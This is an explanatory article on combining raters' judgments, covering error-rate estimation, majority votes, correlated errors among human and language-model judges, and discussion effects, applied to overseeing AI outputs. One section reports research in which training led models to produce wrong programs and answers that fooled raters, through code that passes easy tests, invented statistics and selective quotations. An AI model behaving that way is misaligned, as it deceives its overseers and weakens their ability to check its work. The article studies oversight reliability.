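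Raters' own confidence can be used in place of a test, and Bowman and colleagues used it in their weighted vote. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who never interacted and took the answer of whichever one was more confident. This worked well on a perceptual task. But when most people were wrong, the more confident person's answers were worse than those of the better member of the pair, because people were more confident in answers that more people shared.

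### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate how often raters are wrong when nobody knows the true answers. It requires several people to rate the same items, and it works as follows:

1. Guess the label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as true and work out how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
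3. Use these error rates to work out the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the first guesses, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The method keeps a separate rate for each kind of mistake because these rates affect how strongly a verdict counts as evidence. If a rater accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 2.25, while a rejection multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 6.

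Suppose raters A, B and C check the same 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. All three accept 90% of the correct answers. A accepts 10% of the wrong ones, while B and C each accept half. If their mistakes are independent, B and C will both accept about 139 answers that A rejects. All of these would pass a majority vote, but 90 of them are wrong.

By the majority's labels, A seems to accept 5% of wrong answers, and B and C 32%. A's rejections therefore deserve more weight than B's and C's approvals. In step 3, the probability that each of the 139 disputed answers is correct drops from 100% to 80%. Because these answers now count partly as wrong, the estimated share of wrong answers that B and C accept rises to 38%. The next two rounds lower the probability to 73% and 69%. Dawid and Skene call their procedure "slow but sure". The changes get smaller, but the estimates eventually settle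 at the raters' true error rates, which give each disputed answer a 35% chance of being correct.

The final labels in this example are 90.5% accurate, compared with 86.3% for the majority vote. The false-positive rate falls from 30% to 7.5%, but the share of correct answers that the panel rejects rises from 3% to 11%. Most of the improvement comes from identifying A as the rater to follow, since A alone would have been right 90% of the time.

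*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) applies the method to five dentists who checked X-rays for tooth decay. Four were very good at recognising healthy teeth but less good at recognising decay. The fifth was better at recognising decay than healthy teeth. In 789 cases only the fifth dentist reported decay, and a majority vote would have dismissed all of these reports, whether or not they were correct.

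*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) describes the method's estimates as only locally optimal, so a bad first guess can lead to a bad final answer. Pullin and colleagues found that the usual calculation is overconfident, often putting error rates at exactly zero or one, and recommend a version that tracks the uncertainty. If B and C tended to accept the same wrong answers, the method could rate them as accurate because they agree.

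Two raters are not enough, because when they disagree, their verdicts don't show which one is wrong. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two AI classifiers this way, but used 400 human gold labels to set the starting error rates.

### Doctors of similar skill

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on pooling professionals' judgments, because later tests often reveal whether a diagnosis was right. Wolf and colleagues analyzed 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. Working alone, the radiologists recommended further tests for 76.2% of the women who had cancer and 33.6% of those who did not. The researchers then used a computer to group the radiologists at random and combined the readings within each group.

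Groups of five radiologists, with a suitable quorum, recalled 86.1% of the women with cancer without recalling noticeably more healthy women than one radiologist did. With a stricter quorum, they recalled only 22.6% of the healthy women and still caught about as many cancers as one radiologist. If five radiologists with these average error rates made errors independently, a simple majority should have recalled 91% of the women with cancer and only 21% of the healthy women, so some mammograms must have misled many readers. Gains levelled off at around nine radiologists. Log-odds weights helped only slightly.

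On average, these groups also did better than their own best member. In 2016, a team led by Ralf Kurvers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied when this happens, using more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, the team tried majority voting and taking the most confident doctor's diagnosis. With either rule, a group could beat its best doctor only if its members were similarly accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, the group did worse than its best doctor. This held for groups of different sizes and for groups whose best doctors differed in ability.

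A majority vote of three independent doctors beats the best doctor only if the three are close enough in accuracy that the best doctor's odds of being right are lower than the other two doctors' odds multiplied together. If the best doctor is 90% accurate, with odds of 9 to 1, and the other two are as accurate as each other, those two must each have odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%. If the best doctor is 80% accurate, they must each be above 67%. If the doctors tend to make the same mistakes, the other two usually have to be more accurate still.

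The mammogram readings came from a test set, so no patient's treatment depended on them, and the groups existed only in the analysis. The result is probably sound anyway, since it follows from simple arithmetic. In practice, it is hard to find out who the best doctor is, and seniority seems to be a poor guide. *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting* (2024) reports that giving family doctors equal votes improved diagnoses substantially, while following the most confident doctor barely helped and following the most senior one made diagnoses worse.

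Even when pooling doesn't beat the best person, it makes the result depend less on who does the judging. *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, by Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, found that pooling five decisions cut the variation in detection rates between decision makers by 52% for breast cancer and 54% for skin cancer. In fingerprint analysis, it cut the variation in the equivalent measure by 41%.

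### Voting on AI-written sentences

In the first round of the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 475 people checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. Voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

Condorcet's formula predicts a much larger gain than the 5.5 points the vote added. If five independent raters are each right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote would be right 89.8% of the time, and seven such raters would reach 93.0%. By that formula, 5.5 ratings should have given about 90%, a gain of nearly 15 points. The actual vote was less accurate than the formula predicts for three independent raters (84.5%).

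Ties may explain part of the shortfall, because the researchers counted them as "inaccurate". But if half the sentences had five ratings and half had six, and every tie produced the wrong verdict, independent raters would still have reached about 86.5%. An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote, without explaining the difference. By that figure, voting produced about two thirds of the predicted gain instead of just over a third.

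In a later round, with more practised raters and 3.6 ratings per sentence, voting raised accuracy from 82.7% to 85.8%. It would have reached about 92% if the raters' errors had been independent. These shortfalls most likely arose because many raters got the same sentences wrong.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues also built an AI rater, which was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human vote. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and judges each claim. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs with a faulty format, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that gave that verdict became its confidence.

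They then combined the two kinds of rating, using the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the human majority vote otherwise. People decided only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and the combination was right 89.3% of the time.

| | AI confidence 62% or lower (280 sentences) | AI confidence above 62% (1,638 sentences) | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 60.5% | about 92% | 87.7% |
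| Human majority vote | 71.3% | about 82% | 80.6% |
| Combination | 71.3% | about 92% | 89.3% |

The figures for the 1,638 sentences follow from the other two columns. People's accuracy was about 11 points lower on the sentences the AI was unsure about than on the rest, while the AI's was about 32 points lower. Handing those 280 sentences to people worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and people had less trouble with them than the AI did.

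The improvement over the AI alone is about 30 sentences. This is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI. The rule saves a lot of time, since people have to rate only 15% of the sentences. But no person would see about 125 wrong verdicts that the AI gave with higher confidence.

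Jain and colleagues next tried to improve people's accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. When raters saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, individual accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear overall gain. A later group, which saw the quotations and provided about six ratings per sentence, reached 75.1% individually and 84.5% by majority vote. Using those votes raised the combination's accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. Some of this group had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

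Once raters had more practice, the quotations stopped helping. In the last round, unaided raters scored 74.1% on the doubtful sentences, while those who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence scored 70.0%. Combining unaided raters' votes with the AI's ratings still worked, scoring 90.3%.

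## Errors that raters share

When raters tend to be wrong on the same items, as they probably were in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, their votes contain less information than the same number of independent votes would. Statisticians measure this overlap by the correlation between raters' errors.

### The effective number of raters

Suppose n raters each estimate the same quantity, such as the quality of an answer. Over many items, each rater's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the sum of the errors is the n variances plus the n(n − 1) covariances, or nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n²:

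variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

An average of m independent raters has variance σ²/m. The two averages are equally precise when m equals

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If nine raters' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.4, they are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4) = 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent raters. The average of their nine ratings is therefore only about as precise as the average from two independent raters.

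| Error correlation | 3 raters | 9 raters | 100 raters | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

As the number of raters n grows, the effective number of independent raters approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds for dependent sources in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and noted that these bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

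Adding raters improves a panel's average only up to a limit, because averaging reduces only the errors that raters make separately. Suppose all raters share an error with a standard deviation of 8 points, which raises the scores of some answers and lowers others, and each rater adds a separate error with a standard deviation of 12. The shared error accounts for 64 of the total variance of 208, so the correlation between raters' errors, ρ, is 0.31. Averaging the scores of 36 such raters then reduces error variance only as much as averaging 3.1 independent raters would, and no panel can match more than 3.25.

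A bias that is the same on every item does not affect the correlation ρ, which depends only on how errors vary between items. A panel can therefore have a high effective number of raters and still be badly wrong on average, for example if every rater scores every answer 8 points too high.

### Why the formula does not predict a vote

The effective number describes the precision of an average. The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on whether there are items that most raters get wrong.

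Raters' errors can correlate across a set of questions even when the raters err independently on each question, because they all have trouble with the same ones. For example, in set A, raters might be 95% accurate on half the yes-or-no questions and 55% accurate on the other half. In set B, they might be 85% accurate on four fifths of the yes-or-no questions and 35% accurate on the rest.

| | Set A | Set B |
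|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 75% | 75% |
| Error correlation | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Effective number in a panel of nine | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Majority vote of nine | 81% | 83% |
| Majority vote of several thousand | almost 100% | 80% |

The effective number cannot exceed 4.7 in either set, but a large enough panel would answer nearly every question in set A correctly, because at least a slim majority of raters is right on each one. In set B, adding raters only makes the panel more certain to get a fifth of the questions wrong.

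A low effective number is therefore a reason to check a panel, but it does not prove that voting is useless. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven language models, with three prompts each, checked claims about products against the product descriptions. The 21 judges' errors correlated at 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority vote was still more accurate than any single judge. It matched the reference labels on 95.0% of products. The researchers accepted 89% of the labels without human review because the vote agreed with them, so this figure is somewhat inflated.

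### Nine language models with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to language models that judge text. Developers often use such models in place of human raters. Kohli's panel of nine models, from seven families, read 1,000 pairs of sentences in the main test and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as the gold label.

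The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the panel was equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes, and was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than its best member.

Some correlation is unsurprising, because hard items are hard for every rater. To allow for this, Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators had disagreed. For each model and group, Kohli recorded how often the model gave each answer when each label was correct. A simulation then drew the nine votes independently at those rates, 10,000 times per pair. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real majority. On the other two datasets, the gaps were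 14.0 and 7.6 points.

Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three. But human disagreement may poorly predict which items language models get wrong. If people find an item easy but all nine models get it wrong, the correction would still treat it as easy.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports this reading with a study of 15 models making rough numerical estimates. Once the researchers subtracted a team's average error on each item, its members' remaining errors were almost independent. But the average errors of different models correlated at about 0.65 across items. If the same is true of Kohli's panel, the models err together because the same items mislead them, as in set B, and not because they influence one another's votes in some hidden way.

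The choice of gold label also matters. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. On many of the others, the models may have been marked wrong for siding with a large human minority. But ambiguity cannot fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 high-agreement pairs.

More elaborate voting rules did not help much. Dawid and Skene's method, which can count shared errors as accuracy, scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly below a simple majority. Choosing models from different companies also helped little, since error correlations were only 0.05 higher between models from the same family than between those from different families.

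Raters can agree unanimously and still be wrong. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, by contrast, an expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none. For human votes, Lee and Lee (2017) compared nine domains in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions* and found that the link between the size of a majority and its accuracy took many different forms. A team therefore has to check a sample of its own unanimous verdicts to learn how far it can trust them.

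### How strongly people's errors correlate

Kohli's panel consisted only of models. For comparison, Kohli drew ten human labels for each item and estimated that they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This corresponds to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, far below those of the models.

The comparison favours people because the gold label was the majority answer of the same crowd. If a misleading sentence fools 70 annotators out of 100, their answer becomes the gold label, and the 30 who understood it count as wrong. The calculation therefore leaves out the mistakes that most people share, which are the ones that harm a vote most.

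Questions with known answers give a fairer measure. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, reviewed 28 panels of experts who had estimated quantities whose true values the researchers knew, and recorded whether each estimate was too high or too low. In a panel of eight experts on how released material disperses, the experts' directions of error had an average correlation of 0.55. All eight guessed too low on eight of the 23 questions and too high on another two. Among five property investment managers, the average correlation was 0.32.

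Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels. This is weak evidence that the other panels were independent, because the test detects correlation best in panels with many questions, and the panels where independence was rejected tended to be those with the most questions.

Vision researchers have measured the overlap in people's errors more directly, using a statistic called error consistency. It is 0 when two people fail on the same items only as often as chance would predict from their accuracies, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items. For two equally accurate people, it equals the correlation between their errors. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) analysed an experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and named the object. For pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another,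 the average consistency between people was 0.33.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of visual grouping, reports an average of 0.49 across 45 pairs of people, with a range of 0.15 to 0.81. By the formula, a pair at 0.15 counts as 1.7 independent raters and a pair at 0.81 counts as 1.1. Which people a team combines can therefore matter a good deal.

The evidence closest to AI oversight comes from the student programmers in Wen and colleagues' study, who had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct. Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 between different raters' verdicts. Part of this is harmless, because accurate raters agree whenever they are both right. But verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49. If correctness were the only thing the raters had in common, their verdicts would correlate at about 0.49², or 0.24. Allowing for correctness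 leaves a correlation of

(0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.51.

This estimate is rough because the two published correlations may not cover exactly the same verdicts. If it is about right, no number of such raters would be more useful than two independent ones.

| Raters | Correlation | Most they can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Human annotators, same datasets | 0.08–0.16 | 6–12 |
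| Experts on dispersion | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Property investment managers | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| People naming objects in altered pictures | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| People judging visual grouping | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Programmers with ten minutes | about 0.51 | 2.0 |

The tasks and measures differ too much for a ranking, but the table gives little reason to think that people's errors are generally more independent than those of language models. Kohli's annotators are the exception, but their figure comes from the method most likely to understate the correlation.

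Panels that mix people and AI may do better than panels of only one kind. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image classifiers identify objects in noisy pictures. After accounting for the right answer, they estimated that the correlation between two judges' underlying confidence was about 0.7 for two people, 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers, and only about 0.4 for a person and a classifier. A person and a classifier were usually more accurate together than two people or two classifiers, unless one was much weaker than the other.

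Language models may be less independent of people than those classifiers were, because they learn from what people write. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of three language models with those of a community of human forecasters. On questions resolved before ChatGPT existed, the models and the people tended to be biased on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87, but this figure is based on only five topics and could be due to chance.

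### Why people make the same mistakes

Raters who never meet can still make the same errors because they respond to the same things. In the simplest case, they see the same misleading evidence. For example, several raters might search for the exact wording of a false claim and all find the same unreliable websites.

Time pressure can lead raters to take the same shortcut. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, programmers checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers then built an automatic check that approved any program passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Its verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, almost as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another and more strongly than they correlated with true correctness. A second programmer who also tries two or three easy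 inputs will rarely find a bug that the first one missed.

Missing knowledge is less harmful on its own. If five raters don't know which of two answers is right and guess at random, their errors are independent, and even a few people who know the answer can tip the vote. Missing knowledge does more harm when everyone who lacks it relies on the same clue or default.

For *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked professionals and laypeople to guess the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and so leaned towards a low price. Leaning this way is sensible for one person, but a vote counts the same background knowledge once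 for every voter.

If people who review AI outputs know that nearly all of a system's outputs are fine, each may reasonably accept doubtful ones, and a majority vote will then accept them almost every time. Requiring more than a simple majority for approval would partly correct this.

### Outputs trained to win approval

Training can also produce outputs that exploit a weakness most raters have. Wen and colleagues had 35 readers judge answers about stories and ten student programmers judge programs. The answers and programs came from models before and after reinforcement learning. For programs, the training rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate a shortcut the raters took.

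| Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built from ratings of story answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model built from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers calculated these rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. The raters did not put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

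After training, error rates rose for most raters: 71% of readers with the first reward model, 76% of readers with the second, and 90% of programmers. Pooling their judgments would not correct this. If five readers had judged each answer independently and every wrong answer had been equally convincing, a majority vote would have lowered the false-positive rate from 41% to 33% before training with the first reward model, but raised it from 65% to 77% afterward.

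The programs show how this can happen. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied even more on their tests. The readers saw invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves.

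The 2026 re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in ICLR Blogposts casts doubt on the explanation for the story model's behaviour, because the reward model was never given the story and the main model received only about the first 480 tokens. When they reran the original setup, the main model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. It could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise one, so the main model could only learn to sound convincing.

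Their corrected run, which used the general reward model and a newer language model, did not support the original claim. When they removed the story text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to have depended on both the older model and the missing text.

Wen and colleagues said they deliberately limited the information given to the reward model, since people in a hurry cannot read everything either. That defence is only partly convincing, because a rater with three minutes can at least look up a quotation in the story, whereas the reward model was not given the story at all.

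The human ratings are still valid despite the criticism, because they record how people responded to two sets of outputs, regardless of what produced them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that products trained on users' reactions have done so. But the story results are only weak evidence that ordinary training on annotators' ratings also produces misleading behavior.

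The programming result is less settled. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the training setup and were cut off at the end, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has repeated the experiment without these faults. Even if the result holds up, the researchers deliberately rewarded the raters' shortcut, so it shows what happens when training rewards such a shortcut, not how often training does so by accident.

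### When the minority is right

If most raters make the same mistake, a majority vote will produce the wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues found a method that recovers the right answer in some of these cases. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of other people will give each answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which the researchers call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

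One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes", because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say "no" but expect to be outnumbered. The correct answer, "no", is the surprisingly popular one because it gets more votes than people predicted.

Weighting votes by confidence would not reliably help. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model of two questions that get identical votes and confidence levels but have different right answers. One of the questions is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

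| In the model | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

A rule that uses only votes and confidence must treat the two questions alike, so it gets one of them wrong. The predictions distinguish the questions because they reflect what people know about how others are likely to be misled.

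Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 yes-or-no judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that votes would split fairly evenly, which gave the method little information to use. For art, the method in effect accepted a high price when about 25% of people voted for one, rather than requiring 50%.

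In theory, the method is guaranteed to work only if people have some idea of how others would vote if each answer were true and report their predictions honestly. Above all, some of them must have evidence for the right answer. If everyone has been misled in the same way, there is no informed minority to make the right answer surprisingly popular. Questions with more than two options are even harder. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) constructs cases in which the method picks a wrong answer even though everyone reasons perfectly.

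In AI oversight, a team could ask raters whether a program is correct and what share of other raters would accept it. A rater who tried an unusual input and saw the program fail would reject it and expect most others to miss the fault. If 70% accepted the program but the average prediction was 85%, the surprisingly popular verdict would be that it is wrong, because more raters rejected it than predicted. None of Prelec and colleagues' tests involved AI outputs, and the small panels common in rating work would make the method unreliable. With five raters, one vote moves the result by 20 percentage points, more than the 15-point gap in this example.

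## When discussion between raters corrects errors and when it spreads them

A rater who has seen a program fail on an unusual input can lose a vote to four raters who never tried it. If the five could talk, that rater could share the input and the others could test it themselves. But discussion can turn a right verdict into a wrong one. A rater may drop a vague doubt about an answer just because the others sound sure.

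When raters give each other reasons they can check, the rater who is right has an advantage, because good reasons are usually easier to find for right answers than for wrong ones. Without such reasons, raters may still move toward the view of the group or of its most confident member, and mistakes then spread as easily as right answers.

### An averaging model of influence

The simplest model of conformity treats the outcome of a discussion as an average in which some people count for more than others. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, use a version in which one person has extra influence:

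group's estimate = ω × a₁ + (1 − ω) × ā

Here a₁ is the influential person's initial estimate, and ā is the unweighted average of everyone's initial estimates. The extra influence ω ranges from 0, where everyone has equal influence, to 1, where that person decides alone.

Suppose three raters score an answer that deserves 60 out of 100. Rater A says 62, B says 76 and C says 84. With ω = 0.4, the result depends heavily on which raters have influence.

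| Most influential rater | Group's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 74.0 | 14.0 |
| A | 69.2 | 9.2 |
| B | 74.8 | 14.8 |
| C | 78.0 | 18.0 |

In this example, discussion makes the group's score more accurate if A, the most accurate rater, has the most influence, and less accurate otherwise. This doesn't hold for every set of scores, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. When the correct score is 60, ratings of 50, 63 and 67 already average exactly 60, and giving the most accurate rater extra weight would move the group to 61.2. The effect of discussion depends on whether the most influential rater pulls the average toward the correct score.

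In a real discussion, influence may depend on who talks most, sounds surest or has the highest rank. None of these reliably indicates accuracy. Among family doctors, for example, following the most senior one made diagnoses worse.

The model takes a weighted average of the initial estimates, so it can't give a group an answer outside their range. If a group does reach such an answer, something other than averaging must have produced it, such as reasoning together. This limit makes it easier to tell conformity from argument.

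### When someone can demonstrate the answer

In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, people see four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. They have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose the E and the 4. The right choice is the E and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

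Moshman and Geil reported in 1998 that 70 to 80% of people solved this task when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10 to 20% of people working alone. Maciejovsky and Budescu later found a smaller difference, with 50% solving it in groups and 9% alone.

Gains of this size could come from argument, or from confidence, if the people with the right answer were also the most confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the two explanations. They used another puzzle, in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that nobody can tell, because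 they don't know whether Linda is married.

In one experiment, 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer to a puzzle read a short argument for the right one, written by another participant and containing no sign of how confident that participant was. It persuaded 65 of them (39%), and 62 could then explain the answer correctly. None of the 19 people who started with the right answer changed their minds after reading an argument for the wrong one. Confident people were no harder to persuade; 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the rest. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument was no longer valid, it misled only one of 26 people.

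Trouche and colleagues then had students solve the original puzzle alone and again in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the 22 groups analyzed, at least one member had started with the right answer, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of these groups, one person persuaded others who all agreed on the wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. Three other groups found the right answer although no member had started with it, which the averaging model cannot explain.

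A vote would have done badly on this puzzle. By Condorcet's formula, if each person has a 22% chance of being right, a majority vote of three people is right about 12% of the time, and a vote of five about 7%. Discussion did much better because a group could get the right answer if just one member understood the puzzle.

People are more likely to adopt the right answer when they hear the reason for it than when they only see the answer. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

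These puzzles suit discussion, as Trouche and colleagues intended, because anyone can check the argument about Linda in a few seconds. The researchers also counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it. They excluded one group that had rejected a member's correct answer by arguing, defensibly, that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone.

Researchers have also found that confidence matters even when a problem has a provable answer. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that answer. When the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson found that such failures can happen because the only group member with the right answer is unsure of it and keeps quiet.

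*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments on questions with one compelling wrong answer. Groups often answered incorrectly, even when people could have worked out the right answer by logic. People who first admitted they were unsure learned more than those who were confidently wrong. Trouche and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence made little difference, perhaps because a clear written argument is harder to dismiss than other people's answers.

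In AI oversight, a failing test, a quotation from the source or an arithmetic error comes close to this kind of proof, but a feeling that an answer is slightly too friendly does not. In a five-minute discussion, a reason that takes an hour to verify is no better than an assertion. Argument also gives little protection if someone repeats an invented statistic from the AI's answer and nobody looks it up.

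### When people move toward one another

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied how people influence one another when they don't exchange reasons. They put 144 students into 12 sessions of 12 people and asked each student six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss police had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average estimate for some questions, all 12 estimates for others, and nothing for the rest. They earned money for estimates close to the truth, but not for agreeing with one another.

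When the students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together. The group's average did not become significantly more accurate, but the students became more confident. The true answer also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range, so the range became a worse guide to it.

The title suggests that influence made the crowd's average worse, which isn't quite what happened. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that makes the point clear:

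average squared error of individuals = squared error of the average + variance of the estimates

For raters A, B and C above, the average squared error is about 279, which is the squared error of their average (196) plus the variance (roughly 83). If all three move to their average of 74, the variance falls to zero and each rater has a squared error of 196. The average is as accurate as before, and the individuals are on balance closer to the truth. In the experiment, the error of the group's average also fell slightly.

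When raters converge, the team can learn less from their scores. Scores of 62, 76 and 84 suggest that the answer is hard to judge, but if the raters then all move to 74, their scores look like reliable agreement. A team that rechecks only those items on which raters disagree would skip this item.

Who has influence partly determines whether it also changes the accuracy of the average. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to different patterns of influence. According to Penn Engineering, more than 1,300 people estimated quantities such as the calories on a plate of food. Some were in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of contacts, others were in networks of the same size with one opinion leader connected to everyone, and a control group had no network.

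Estimates tended to improve in the equal networks. People with better estimates were less inclined to revise them, so they moved the others toward the correct answer without anyone having to identify them as experts. In the centralized networks, opinion leaders were more likely to worsen their group's judgment than to improve it.

But concentrated influence is sometimes better than equal influence. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that it tended to improve the average when the initial estimates included a few extremely high guesses. In Lorenz and colleagues' data, for example, students' first guesses of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 inhabitants per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184, because a few guesses were far too high. Giving more influence to almost any typical student would have moved that average closer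 to the truth.

This exception probably matters little for rating AI outputs. The median guess was 130, so a team could protect itself from wild guesses by taking the median, without giving anyone extra influence. Scores out of 100 and probabilities are also capped, which limits how far one extreme rating can distort an average.

### Averaging a few discussion groups

Discussion and pooling can also work together. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 5,180 people at a live event. A speaker asked eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and people had 20 seconds to write down each answer. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

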